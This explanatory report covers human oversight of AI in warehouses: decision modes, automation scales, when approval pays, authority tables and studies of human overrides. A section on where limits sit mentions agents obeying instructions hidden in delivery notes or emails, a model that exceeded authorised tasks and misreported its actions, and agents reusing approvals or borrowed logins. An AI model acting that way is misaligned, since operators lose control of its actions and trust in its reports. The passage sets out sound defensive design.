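# Human oversight of AI in warehouses: when systems should advise, act under supervision or act alone

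## What do warehouse systems decide, and what do advisory, supervised and independent mean?

Warehouse software has kept stock records for decades, and it now also makes a growing share of the decisions on the floor, such as which rack a pallet goes to, which worker walks to which aisle, and how a robotic arm grips a bottle. For each of these decisions, the warehouse operator (the company that runs the site) must decide whether the software may only recommend, act while a person approves or watches, or act alone. Human oversight means the arrangements through which people check, correct or stop what these systems do.

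Companies expect to hand more of these decisions to AI soon. A 2026 survey by a logistics laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Mecalux, which sells warehouse technology, gathered nearly 2,000 responses from professionals in 21 countries. MHL News' *AI Will Make 25% of Warehouse Decisions for 50% of Companies* reports that 57% of companies expect AI to "make or execute" over a quarter of their day-to-day warehouse decisions on its own by 2028. These are expectations, and a vendor helped collect them. The wording also combines making a decision with executing it, though a warehouse can hand over either one without the other.

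### One order, from delivery to dispatch

Suppose a lorry delivers a pallet of shampoo to an online shop's warehouse. A worker at the dock scans the label, which records the pallet in the warehouse management system, the software that tracks stock and issues the tasks that move it. The software must then choose where to store the pallet, a decision known in the trade as slotting. Simple systems follow fixed rules, such as keeping fast sellers near the packing benches, heavy goods low down and shampoo away from food. Others forecast demand and rank the free locations by how much walking they would save. In MHL News' *Warehouses Moving to Operational Deployment of AI*, an analyst at the research firm Gartner named slotting and labour forecasting as proven uses of AI that companies should tackle before they expand into agents.

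The pallet now stands eight metres up, so cartons have to come down to a shelf at ground level before anyone can pick a single bottle. Replenishment means deciding when to bring them down and how many. If they come too late, the picker finds an empty shelf, and if they come too early, the shampoo takes up space that other goods need. Some developers now give this decision to an AI agent, which is software, usually built on a language model, that plans and carries out several steps through other software. *Agentic WMS* (Mello, 2026), a tutorial for Java programmers, describes an agent that gathers the context, makes the replenishment decision and acts when necessary. Mello does not set out to build a complete warehouse management system, and the tutorial is not evidence of how such an agent would perform on a live site. Companies also have to make replenishment decisions across a network of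 warehouses. MIT's Center for Transportation and Logistics (MIT CTL, 2026) announced a simulator, developed with Mecalux, that works through thousands of scenarios and recommends how much stock each warehouse should hold and when to replenish it.

On the afternoon of the order, somebody also has to decide how many people pick, pack and unload lorries. A shift manager can do this from experience, and software can provide a forecast for comparison. NVIDIA's *Multi-Agent Warehouse AI Command Layer Enables Operational Excellence and Supply Chain Intelligence*, the company's account of its own product, describes a more ambitious system in which a group of agents above the warehouse management system uses equipment readings, workload and manuals to recommend actions with a justification.

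Once the order reaches the floor, software has to pick a mobile robot to fetch the shampoo and a path for it to take. Two programs may share this decision: the central control system, which has a map of the whole building, and the vehicle's own software, which senses only its immediate surroundings. Markaj, Jobs and Gehlhoff (2026), in *World-Model-Aware Responsibility Allocation in Heterogeneous Logistics Systems*, simulated a case in which the two conflict. The central system sent two vehicles to a transfer point that an out-of-date message had marked as ready, although its machinery was still moving. Both vehicles committed, the second 12 seconds into the run, and neither transfer finished. In another run of the same scenario, the leading vehicle was given authority at 7 seconds, when it came close to the point. Its sensor reading corrected the central record, the central system held the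 other vehicle back, and both transfers finished. A single scenario with two vehicles and hand-set thresholds is thin support for the remedy, but it does show that "the system decides" can be ambiguous when more than one system is involved.

The robot brings its load to a robotic arm, which must lift out one bottle. Software uses a camera image to choose where and at what angle the gripper should take hold. Körber, which sells such equipment, claims in *AI robotic picking systems* that the arms handle unknown items without manual programming and need roughly one human intervention for every 300 to 400 picks. At an assumed 600 picks an hour, that would mean an intervention every 30 to 40 minutes, though the rate presumably depends a good deal on the goods.

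The remaining decisions are about packing: the size of the box, the padding, and whether to bag the shampoo and the hairbrush separately in case the shampoo leaks. Software can work out the smallest suitable box from the items' recorded dimensions. A worker or a machine then fills it, and a sorter sends the parcel to a loading door.

Some of these decisions leave a person much more time to take part than others. A manager can spend several minutes thinking about staffing, but a robotic arm that makes 600 picks an hour has six seconds for each pick, and only part of that time is available for choosing the grip.

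### Doing the work and choosing the work

Automation means that a machine does the work, while autonomy means that it chooses what to do. A conveyor carries cartons all day and chooses nothing, so it is highly automated but has no autonomy. A robotic arm that chooses its own grip has both, but some arms have no autonomy. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) describes a factory arm that follows a fixed sequence of motions without sensing anything, and carries on even when the part is missing.

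Warehouses have long used the opposite combination, in which software makes the choices and people do the physical work. Since the late 1990s, many pickers have worn headsets through which software directs them to a location and an item, and they read out a code to confirm. Software chooses nearly every step they take, although the site would look manual to a visitor because people do the walking.

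Körber's *Automation isn't the decision — defining the boundary is* grades the two properties separately, and one of its examples shows why that is sensible. A layer picker, which lifts a whole layer of cartons off a pallet, does all the lifting but makes very few decisions. Its conventional sensor sometimes reports an obstacle that is only a piece of plastic film, and the machine stops. An AI vision system can check again and let the work continue, but only if it confirms that the obstacle is harmless, and only under a procedure that people have approved beforehand.

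### Three modes and one pallet

Sales of the shampoo have picked up, and the software calculates that moving the pallet from aisle 12 to aisle 3 would save walking.

In advisory mode the system recommends, and a person decides and acts. A screen shows the proposed move and the expected saving. The supervisor, who oversees the system on site or remotely and can correct or stop it, accepts or rejects the proposal. If she accepts, a worker drives a forklift to aisle 12 and moves the pallet to aisle 3. This adds a second check without any extra design, because the driver will notice if aisle 3 is full.

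In supervised mode, the system acts, and a person either approves each action first or monitors the system and can intervene. If approval is required, a driverless forklift waits until the supervisor presses a button. If she is only monitoring, the forklift sets off at once, and she can stop it from her screen.

Independent mode means that the system acts within set limits without approval or live monitoring, and people review the records afterwards. For example, the warehouse operator might allow up to thirty moves a night of non-hazardous goods under 800 kilograms, in aisles 1 to 20, between ten at night and five in the morning. These written conditions are the permission's operating limits. Moving a 900-kilogram pallet would fall outside them and is therefore an exception, a situation that the system is unable or not permitted to resolve alone and must pass to a person or to a safe fallback.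 In the morning, the supervisor reviews the log of the night's moves.

A mode describes what a system is allowed to do, not how capable it is, so a crude fixed rule can run in independent mode and a very capable model can stay advisory for years. Sellers' autonomy tiers therefore don't correspond directly to these modes. Körber's lowest tier consists of hard-coded rules "with human confirmation for exceptions". If people confirm only the exceptions, routine cases presumably go ahead without them, and a system on that tier may already be acting alone for most of the day.

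### Approval and monitoring

People in the trade use "supervision" to mean both approval and monitoring. The difference matters most when the supervisor does nothing, for example because she is on the telephone for ten minutes. If the forklift needs her approval to move a pallet from aisle 12 to aisle 3, the pallet stays in aisle 12 and other moves queue up behind it. If she only monitors the forklift, the pallet arrives in aisle 3 whether or not it should have. Requiring approval therefore delays every good decision, while monitoring lets a bad one go ahead if nobody catches it in time.

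Monitoring also requires an action slow enough to interrupt. A forklift may take a few minutes to cross the building and can stop halfway with the pallet intact. An agent that corrects a stock record finishes in a fraction of a second, so in practice a supervisor with the power to stop it can only find and reverse the error afterwards. Such an agent is operating in independent mode, even if it is labelled supervised. Even when an action is slow enough to interrupt, watching is hard to sustain. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) described jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

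Engineers often write "human in the loop" when a person must approve an action and "human on the loop" when a person monitors the system and can step in. Respondents to the MIT and Mecalux survey most often reported human-on-the-loop oversight. According to MHL News, they also reported that agents decide inventory movements without human approval in 51% of the agentic use cases. That figure is an upper bound on independent operation, because "without approval" covers both movements that someone monitors and movements that nobody watches.

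### The ten levels of 1978

Attempts to grade how work is divided between people and computers predate warehouse robots. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, used for tasks such as finding and recovering objects. Steering every joint of a distant arm over a slow link is laborious, so it makes sense for a computer at the site to handle some of the movement under a person's direction. They graded such arrangements on a scale of ten levels. The table paraphrases the version of the scale that later became standard and shows which of the three modes is nearest to each level.

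| Level | What the computer does | Nearest mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts | None |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Advisory |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Advisory |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Advisory |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Supervised, with approval |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Supervised, with monitoring |
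| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Independent |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Independent |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer so decides | None: people cannot count on a record |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | None |

Levels 5 and 6 capture the difference between approval and veto exactly, including what happens when the person doesn't respond. The scale fits other cases less well. No level describes a supervisor who stops the forklift halfway down the aisle, because the veto at level 6 comes before the action starts. The larger problem is that the scale covers how an action is chosen and carried out, but includes little about where the computer's information came from. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that readers had taken the levels more seriously than he had expected.

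### Four stages, four grades

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Each stage can be automated to a different level, from low to high. They wanted to give designers an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, because automation changes what people do as well as taking tasks away from them.

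Replenishment shows why it is useful to divide the work into stages. Scanners and the warehouse management system update the count of shampoo on the shelf, and the software forecasts tomorrow's sales, both without human approval. The software then proposes bringing down six cartons, and a worker decides whether to fetch them. The system is independent in gathering and analysing information and advisory in deciding, while a person does the acting. Calling the whole arrangement "advisory" would be misleading because no person has checked the count, and so would calling it "largely autonomous", because a worker has to move the cartons.

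A single score for a whole site makes this worse, as a small invented calculation shows. Grade each stage from 1 to 10. At one warehouse the software gathers and analyses everything (10 and 10), suggests a move (4), and leaves a person to carry it out (1). At another, workers count the stock by hand and type in the result (1), the software suggests a forecast that a planner adopts (4), and from there the software chooses the moves and driverless forklifts make them (10 and 10). Both sites total 25 and average 6.25. Now put a wrong count into each. At the site where people do the moving, a driver arrives at the shelf and can see that the number is wrong. At the site with driverless forklifts, no person looks at the shelf between the typing error and the arrival of the pallet. (The grades are ranks and not quantities, so the average was never quite legitimate, but a site score invites exactly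 this sum.)

Recent scales still use one number. Mirsky adapts the levels of self-driving cars to artificial agents in general, from L0 for no autonomy to L5 for full autonomy. The example for L4 is a warehouse robot that navigates and manages inventory inside a fenced facility while supervisors can override it. An override is a person's departure from what the system recommended or had begun to do. The scale suits Mirsky's purpose of discussing when an agent should refuse an instruction, but it is less useful to a warehouse operator. Finding a path and managing stock are separate decisions, and errors in each have different consequences. Supervisors can also have the power to override the robot whether they are watching a screen or have gone home.

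Replying to the engineer David Kaber's defence of levels of automation, Jamieson and Skraaning called the predictive value of such models questionable and disputed that they usefully inform the design of highly automated systems. Their objection weakens attempts to predict from a level how well people and machines will perform together. It has less force against using the stages to specify what a system may do. An operator can let software count the shampoo and forecast its sales alone, but require approval before the pallet moves. Companies tend to grant authority by type of action, so the operator can set a different rule for a refund.

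## How do companies decide what a system may do without approval?

A company may let software move a pallet without approval but have a person check every refund, even if the software is equally accurate at both, because mistakes in the two tasks have different consequences. Companies can compare actions on five points: how much damage a wrong action would do, whether someone could reverse it, how much time there is to respond, whether anyone would notice the error, and how familiar the situation is.

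### Five criteria

Michiel Veenman, a vice president at Körber, which sells automated warehouse systems, uses two cases to show why the size of the possible loss matters. If a wrong decision could send medication to the wrong patient, he says, nobody would accept a process without a person in the loop. If the worst outcome is a damaged six-pack of soda and the system saves a lot of labour, he would decide differently. Körber gains when customers allow more autonomy, so his advice on medication, which gives up a possible sale, is a little more credible than his advice on soda. Most goods fall between these two cases, and their price is a poor guide to the harm a mistake could cause. A cake mix containing nuts costs about the same as the nut-free version, but a customer with a nut allergy who receives the wrong one could die.

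A wrong pallet move is easy to reverse with another forklift trip. Other actions become expensive to reverse after a certain point. Redirecting a parcel to a different loading door takes a minute while it is still in the building, but once the lorry has left, the company must pay for a return and a second delivery. The warehouse operator could therefore let software reassign parcels until loading begins and require approval after that. Correcting a stock record does not always undo the mistake, because the wrong number may already have triggered a purchase order and the supplier may have dispatched the goods.

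A lack of time can be a reason not to require approval. A robotic arm with six seconds for each pick, for example, cannot wait for a supervisor to answer. Slower actions have deadlines too, and an order may miss its lorry if a supervisor takes 20 minutes to approve a move. But a lack of time doesn't make an action safe to leave to the system. If an action is both urgent and potentially harmful, the company can give the system a safer fallback, such as setting the item aside for a person to deal with later. Körber lists four criteria for handing a decision to a person (time, confidence, variance and impact) and advises companies to settle the fallbacks in advance so that no one has to improvise under pressure.

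Whether anyone would notice an error depends largely on the later steps in the warehouse. Suppose a packing bench weighs each finished parcel and compares the result with the expected weight. The scale will catch a missing bottle of shampoo, but not a bottle for dry hair packed in place of one for oily hair, since both weigh the same. The customer will be the first to notice that mistake. If a later step reliably reveals a certain kind of error, the company has less need to check for it beforehand.

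The last criterion is whether the system has handled similar situations before. A system that has placed thousands of pallets of shampoo may never have handled a pallet of garden furniture, or the same shampoo during a half-price promotion. In Körber's account, systems handle small, defined disruptions alone, such as a missing item or a pallet of the wrong dimensions, and hand over to a person when they reach a set threshold. Körber also describes a case where less autonomy is better. Autonomous vehicles carry pallets from the warehouse to a production line and stop there, because the remaining work of opening boxes and feeding different materials into several machines is infrequent and varied. A robot for that work would need a complicated gripper and would stand idle for long stretches.

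A good result on four of the five criteria doesn't make up for a bad result on the other. Correcting a stock record, for example, is usually cheap, quick to undo, familiar and not urgent, but a wrong correction is very hard to notice. Every later decision about that item, from replenishment to reordering, will rely on the wrong count until a picker finds an empty shelf or somebody counts the stock.

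### Who can do the work, and what a mistake would cost

*AI Can Improve How Humans and Robots Work*, a 2025 MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East article from MIT's Digital Supply Chain Lab, sorts warehouse work by how much human capability it needs and how much autonomy the robots have. It calls work "robot-in-lead" when the robots have high autonomy and people mainly oversee them. Its examples include DHL's robots that unload cargo for some health care customers and the mobile robots that pick shoes for the retailers Zalando and Lloyd. The reverse is "human-in-lead", as at the Chinese online retailer JD.com, where people choose the box and padding before robotic arms seal the box and attach the label.

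Elementary collaboration falls between these: centrally controlled vehicles bring racks to workers who pick the items, as in the systems Amazon made popular. Advanced collaboration would combine capable people with highly autonomous robots, for example by matching the robots' pace to each worker's. The article presents it as a goal for companies.

This framework shows who can do a job well at present, but it does not measure how serious a mistake would be. Unloading health care goods is robot-in-lead at DHL, while Körber would keep a person involved in deciding which patient receives a medicine. These positions are compatible because a badly unloaded carton and a misdirected medicine have very different consequences, but the framework does not account for that difference. Choosing a box at JD.com is human-in-lead, although a box one size too large wastes only some cardboard and padding. A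 company that based its decision on consequences might let software choose the box alone, even if a person would choose slightly better.

The framework is more useful for judging who could act as a reviewer. At many sites, lights show workers which bin to pick from, and according to the article this work draws little on their own experience. A company that organises jobs this way cannot assume that the same workers will be good at spotting a bad proposal from the software. The article supports its categories with examples from companies but does not compare error rates or losses between them, so it is better suited to describing a site than to justifying a particular division of work.

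### When an approval step pays

Approval costs something every time, but prevents a loss only when the action was wrong and the reviewer realises it. Let p be the chance that a proposed action is wrong, d the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches, and L the loss if a wrong action goes ahead. Let c be the cost of the reviewer's time and w the cost of making the action wait. An approval step pays when

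p × d × L > c + w

The left side is the average loss that review prevents per action, and the right side is the cost of reviewing each action, whether it was right or wrong.

Suppose that 1% of a system's pallet moves are wrong and that a supervisor who reviews every move catches 60% of those. Each review takes 40 seconds of her time, which costs the company €0.40, and the delay costs another €0.10. If a wrong move costs the company €50, review saves an average of 0.01 × 0.6 × €50 = €0.30 per move, which is less than the €0.50 it costs. If a wrong move costs €5,000, because the pallet holds parts that a factory needs the same day, review saves €30 per move. Review is worth its cost when a wrong move would cost more than €0.50 ÷ 0.006, or about €83.

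The loss, L, depends on how easily an error can be reversed and how likely someone is to notice it. Suppose a misplaced pallet costs €10 to put back and €30 for each day pickers can't find it. If a driver notices within the shift, the loss is €10. If nobody notices for four days, it is €130, which is above the break-even figure. A nightly scan of the racks to find misplaced pallets might therefore do more good than an approval button, and it doesn't delay anything.

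The least certain number is usually d, the share of wrong moves the supervisor catches. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable. They argue that users are told in interfaces and guidelines to check an agent's work but given almost no means of doing so, and that long use of automation weakens the skills they need for checking. Their position paper draws on earlier research and does not measure warehouse supervisors, but warehouse conditions give reason to take the argument seriously. NVIDIA, in promoting its own software, describes supervisors who deal with more than twelve classes of equipment and thousands of tasks a shift. If such a supervisor catches only 10% of wrong moves, the break-even loss rises from €83 to €500. She may also be using the same out-of-date stock record as the software,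 in which case reading it carefully will not stop her from approving the same mistake.

Reviewers also reject good proposals. If r is the share of good actions that the reviewer rejects, and G is the value lost each time, the condition becomes

p × d × L > c + w + (1 − p) × r × G

With r at 3% and G at €20, wrong rejections cost 0.99 × 0.03 × €20 = €0.59 per move, more than the review and the delay combined. The break-even loss rises to about €182. If people reject many more good proposals than bad ones, an approval step can make results worse, and a company might get better results by making the recommendation binding, as some do with staffing recommendations.

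A company can require approval for only the riskier actions. Suppose the software makes ten mistakes in 1,000 pallet moves, six of them among the 100 moves that involve a product new to the warehouse. Suppose also that each mistake costs €50, each review costs €0.50, and reviewers catch 60% of mistakes and reject no correct moves. Reviewing all 1,000 moves then saves €300 but costs €500. Reviewing only the 100 moves of new products saves €180 and costs €50, a net gain of €130, although mistakes in the other 900 moves go unchecked. This works only if the risky moves share a feature that the software can recognise, such as a product's first month in stock.

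### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that a company can put a price on the loss and is willing to accept it. Neither assumption holds for injuries. If a reviewer catches only 60% of dangerous movements, approval gives poor protection to anyone in the aisle, whatever value the company assigns to L. Körber treats safety as an absolute requirement: "A system can only be autonomous if it's still 100% safe." No machine literally meets that standard, but a company can provide an emergency stop and other protections that work even when the reviewer has missed the danger.

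Someone other than the company may also bear the loss. A company that sends the wrong medicine might pay for little more than a replacement, while the patient ends up in hospital. If the company counts only its own costs in L, it can conclude that review is too expensive in the cases where other people most need it. For patient safety, Veenman advises being careful "almost to the point of 'don't do it'". For some decisions, the law determines whether approval is needed, regardless of the calculation.

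Comparing the cost of review with the average loss it prevents can mislead when losses are rare but large. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a €500,000 loss, perhaps by cancelling every order for a major customer. If a review costs €0.50 and reviewers catch 60% of harmful actions, review would save an average of only €0.30 per action (0.000001 × 0.6 × €500,000), less than it costs. But the agent takes 730,000 actions a year, so the chance of at least one such loss in that time is about 52%, and a small company might not survive it. The inputs are also hard to trust, because a new system's records cannot establish a chance of one in a million, and a reviewer who has approved hundreds of thousands of harmless actions is unlikely to catch 60% of the harmful ones. It would be better to make the action impossible, for instance by limiting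 how many orders the agent can cancel in an hour.

The formula also treats each action separately, although mistakes often come in groups. If software makes 30 pallet moves a night and 1% are wrong, there could be one bad move every three nights or so. There could also be 99 good nights followed by one on which all 30 moves are wrong because someone loaded an old map of the aisles. The average error rate is the same, but on the bad night the pallets may block the aisles and leave the morning shift unable to pick anything. If a supervisor had to approve the first three moves each night, they would have a chance to spot the old map while reviewing only a tenth of the moves.

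### Where companies say they draw the line

The MIT and Mecalux survey, published in November 2026, asked companies which decisions they let AI agents make. Maritime Logistics Professional's *Study Finds AI Likely to Make More Than 25% of Warehouse Operational* (2026) reports that agents decide inventory movements without human approval in 51% of agentic use cases and data corrections in 42%. Agents may make commitments to customers in 22% of use cases and financial decisions in 12%.

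This order roughly fits the criteria, because a company can move a pallet back more easily than it can withdraw a promise to a customer or recover money it has paid out. But the figures may partly reflect what the agents are for. An agent that only decides where pallets go never needs to issue a refund, so it would be among the 88% of use cases without financial authority even if nobody had considered giving it any. The percentages would measure caution better if they covered only agents whose work involves money.

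Surprisingly, the figure for data corrections is not far below the figure for inventory movements, although a wrong stock record is much harder to notice than a pallet in the wrong place. Companies may restrict these corrections to small amounts or check them afterwards, which a percentage would not show. They may also be judging corrections by how easy they are to undo, and overlooking how long a mistake may go unnoticed.

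MH&L's *Reinventing Supply Chains with Human-Agent Operations* reports a poll of 1,000 senior executives by the consultancy Capgemini, in which 84% wanted people to keep the authority to validate AI-generated decisions. Only 25% expected fully automated supply chains within three to five years, down from 37% in 2025. These results may be consistent with the MIT and Mecalux figures, since a manager can keep the authority to check pallet moves and rarely use it. But the two surveys differ sharply on how common agents are. Capgemini found that 22% of organisations had piloted or implemented AI agents in their supply chains, while 56% of the MIT and Mecalux respondents reported agentic AI at large-scale deployment or full integration. The surveys used different questions and sampled different groups, but a gap that large suggests that people disagree about what counts as an agent.

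The MIT and Mecalux survey also found that 46% of companies with comprehensive, actively enforced AI rules reported significant, documented improvements from agentic AI, compared with 23% of the others. For generative AI, which produces text and other content, the figures were 51% and 26%. The differences remained after the researchers accounted for deployment status, region, industry and budget, but they acknowledge that this is an association. The survey asked about documented improvements, and companies that enforce AI rules probably also keep better records, so they can document improvements that less organised companies may have achieved without measuring them. Companies with early successes may also have become more willing to spend money on governance.

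All these answers come from the companies themselves. Respondents reported at least moderate improvement in 81% of agentic use cases, but significant, quantified and documented gains in only 36%. About three in four applications had been at their current stage for less than a year, so many companies have yet to see how their agents handle a full cycle of peaks, promotions and stocktakes. As a seller, Mecalux also has a commercial interest in the results. It supported the founding of the laboratory that ran the survey with it, according to MIT CTL's *MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics Launches Lab Supported by Mecalux*. The figures give a useful rough account of common practice, but they don't show that 51% is a sensible level of authority or that agents use that authority well.

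### A sample authority table

A warehouse operator can turn the criteria into a table that lists each action an agent may take. The table below is an invented example for an online shop that sells cosmetics and some medicines. Its first four rows correspond to the survey's categories.

| Action by the agent | Mode and cap | Goes to a person when | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a pallet | Independent: 30 moves a night, each under 800 kg, non-hazardous goods, aisles 1 to 20 | No scan in the past 24 hours shows the destination empty, or an order leaving within two hours needs the stock | Inventory manager |
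| Correct a stock record | Independent: 5 units and €40 of stock per item per day, 50 items a day | The item needs a second correction within a week, or it is a medicine | Stock control manager |
| Promise a later delivery date | Independent: one day's delay, 40 orders a day | The delay is longer, or the same order is already late | Customer service manager |
| Issue a refund | Supervised, with approval of each refund: up to €200 each, 30 a day | Always for approval; above €200 a person issues the refund | Finance manager |
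| Release an order containing medicine | Advisory: the agent may release none | Always; a pharmacist decides and releases the order | Chief pharmacist |

With these caps, the agent can make false corrections to at most €2,000 worth of stock a day (50 items at €40 each). The company can decide whether it could bear that loss without estimating how often the agent is wrong. The €40 limit is about half the break-even loss of €83 in the earlier example, because a wrong count may also lead to an unnecessary purchase or a cancelled order. For the same reason, the company might hold back any purchase order resulting from an agent's correction until a worker has counted the shelf.

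Each cap needs a time period as well as an amount. If the limit were five units per correction, an agent could remove twenty units from the record by making four corrections in a row. This could happen without any attempt to evade the rule, since repeating a permitted step is an obvious way to finish a task. A daily limit per item prevents this, and the limit of 50 items reduces the damage if the agent makes the same mistake throughout the warehouse.

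An escalation rule has to state who receives the case, how long that person has to answer and what happens if no answer comes. For example, if the agent proposes delaying an order by three days, the request goes to the customer service desk and, after 30 minutes without a reply, to the duty manager. If neither replies, the agent makes no promise and the order stays in the queue. Chilled goods would spoil while the request waits, so the rule might tell the agent to send them to cold storage in the meantime. The company also has to estimate how many cases its rules will produce. If 40 requests an hour reach a desk where one person can properly consider 15, people will start approving them without reading them.

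A live table would put a person's name beside each job title. The named person, who owns that row, reviews the records, can tighten the limits immediately, and has to justify any request to loosen them. If two departments share a row, each may assume that the other is checking it. The owner must also know the work. A finance manager can judge a pattern of refunds, but would probably not notice that the agent keeps sending heavy pallets to racks that are awkward for the night shift.

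### Where the limits have to sit

To change a stock record, an AI agent calls a function in the warehouse management system and supplies the item, the new quantity and the reason. A company can therefore place a limit in the agent's written instructions or in the function itself.

An instruction such as "never correct more than five units" influences what a language model does but does not guarantee that it will comply. The model may lose track of the rule during a long task or misjudge whether it applies. It may also follow a contrary instruction in a delivery note or a customer's email. More capable models may still have this problem. OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after tests in which the model tended to exceed its authorised tasks and sometimes misreported its actions (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

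A limit written into the function applies even if the agent misread its instructions or never received them. When the agent asks to remove eight units of shampoo from the record, the warehouse management system checks which account made the request, whether the item is a medicine, and how much the agent has already corrected that day. Eight exceeds the limit of five, so the system rejects the request and passes the case to the stock control manager.

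This only works if the agent has no other way to make the change. It needs its own account, with access only to the functions in its table. If it uses a shift manager's login, it has all of her permissions, and the records will show her name beside its actions. The agent must not be able to edit its own limits or write directly to the database. Approvals also need limits. When the finance manager approves a €120 refund on one order, the software should accept that approval only once, for that order and amount, and let it expire after perhaps an hour. Otherwise the agent could use it for a different refund.

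The function should also recheck the conditions just before it acts. A supervisor may approve a pallet move at 22:00 because aisle 3 has a free location, and a driver may fill that location at 22:10. If the driverless forklift sets off at 22:15 without rechecking, it will have nowhere to put the pallet when it arrives.

Written instructions are still useful, because an agent given its limits in writing will waste less time on requests that the software will reject, and can prepare a clear case for the person who has to decide. If the stock function rejected two of the agent's requests last week and 60 today, something has changed, and the owner should be told before the morning review. The software that handles the requests should log rejections and completed actions, because an agent's own summary of its work may be wrong.

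Sellers often promise "guardrails" without explaining where they operate. NVIDIA, for example, says its warehouse agents work under strict safety and compliance guardrails. A buyer can test this on a copy of the system by removing a limit from the agent's instructions and then asking it to make a 500-unit correction that exceeds the limit. If the record changes, the limit existed only in the instructions.

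No function can detect a wrong action that falls within its limits, and permitted actions can cause problems in combination. An agent might correct an item's stock from four units to zero, and another program might respond by cancelling the item's open orders, without either breaking a rule. The company therefore also has to trace and limit what each permitted action triggers in other systems.

Older warehouse software can make this difficult. Maritime Logistics Professional reports that 40% of respondents in the MIT and Mecalux survey named integration with older systems as the main constraint on expanding generative AI. Some older systems give outside programs only one account, which can change everything. A company can put a small program between such a system and the agent. This program holds the login, checks each request against the authority table and forwards only what the table allows.

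## Do people improve the software's decisions when they override it?

At the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese online retail group, software tells packers which items to put into which box and in what order. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that doing so made packing slower. A company could respond by training packers to follow instructions more strictly, or it could trust their judgment because they have the goods in their hands. The better choice depends on why they depart from the instructions.

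### Why packers took a larger box

Conventional packing software tries to fill as much of each box as possible, and when workers at Alibaba deviated from its choice, they usually took a larger box. Sun and colleagues distinguish two kinds of deviation. In an information deviation, the worker knows something that the software does not, and finds a better solution. For example, the stock record might list a winter coat at the size it had in the supplier's carton, but the packer can see that it has puffed up and no longer fits. In a complexity deviation, the software's solution would work, but the worker dislikes it, can't manage it or chooses not to follow it exactly. For example, seven oddly shaped items may fit a small box in only one arrangement, and a packer with a queue of orders may take a larger box after the first failed attempt.

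If the coat's recorded size is wrong, the company should correct the record so that the next packer gets a suitable box. If the arrangement is too fiddly, accurate dimensions won't help, and the packer needs an easier instruction. But the log may look the same in both cases, because it records only that the packer used a larger box.

Sun and colleagues used machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data, to predict which orders workers were likely to switch to a larger box. Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, explains that their new algorithm assigned these "targeted packages" a larger box from the start, so that packers lost less time to boxes that were awkward to fill.

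Sun and colleagues report that the test ran from 27 August to 9 September 2018 and involved 757 workers and 782,360 packages. Each order was randomly assigned to the new algorithm or Alibaba's original one. Random assignment of so many orders should make the two groups nearly equal in characteristics such as worker speed and order complexity. Differences in these could have explained a difference in packing time if the company had instead used each algorithm in a different warehouse. Packers could still switch boxes under either algorithm.

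For targeted packages, the rate of switching to a larger box fell from 29.5% with the original algorithm to 23.8% with the new one, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. The prediction also seems to have worked fairly well, since the 29.5% rate is about five times the 5.8% rate of departures across all packages.

The prediction was still far from precise. Out of 1,000 targeted packages, workers using the original algorithm would have moved 295 to a larger box and left 705 as they were. If the new algorithm enlarges the box for all 1,000, it prevents a net 57 switches but uses extra cardboard on about 700 orders that didn't need it. Those 57 packages are also unlikely to account for all the time saved. A 4.5% saving across 1,000 packages equals the time needed to pack 45 of them, so each avoided switch would have to save almost 80% of an average packing time. That is possible if a packer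 has to empty the box and start again, but some of the saving probably comes from packers filling larger boxes faster.

Miller says the company may spend more on box material but saves more than that by avoiding delays. While the paper was still under revision, she projected that Alibaba could save more than $2.6 million a year. The 4.5% applies only to targeted packages. If one order in ten were targeted and took as long to pack as any other, the saving across all orders would be 0.45%.

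The results are more useful to a company for writing instructions than for judging how well packers choose boxes. An instruction that allows for what packers will probably do can work better than one that uses less cardboard in theory. Some of the 5.8% may have been mistakes, but they still helped show which instructions were hard to follow.

### When managers change stock orders

A packer can see that an item doesn't fit, but a manager who overrides replenishment software often sees only the data on a screen. She may still know things about the store or its customers that aren't in the data.

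The evidence most favourable to managers comes from a supermarket chain whose software proposed orders that store managers could change. In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2010) analysed orders, shipments and sales for 19,417 combinations of item and store across five stores. Managers consistently moved orders from peak days to earlier, quieter ones. For example, if the software proposed ten cases of shampoo for a busy Friday, a manager might order six for Wednesday instead. The store would hold those six cases for two days longer, but staff could shelve them while the aisles were quiet.

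The software had ignored the cost of handling goods inside the store and the extra sales that better-stocked shelves might bring. Van Donselaar and colleagues concluded from the pattern of changes that managers were allowing for both. The changes depended on factors such as available shelf space and case size relative to average demand, which makes sense if managers were worried about handling. The study analysed past orders at five stores without random assignment, so it is weaker evidence of cause than the Alibaba experiment.

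Van Donselaar and colleagues then built a method that learned from the managers' changes and adjusted the software's proposals accordingly. The method spread the handling work more evenly than the managers had, while keeping a similar number of days' stock. The managers had noticed something the software left out, but they corrected for it less consistently than a program could once researchers had identified it.

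In an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts, merchants could override a data-driven tool used in deciding which products to remove from the range. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) found that the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. The overrides increased profitability for products whose sales were still growing but reduced it for mature and declining ones.

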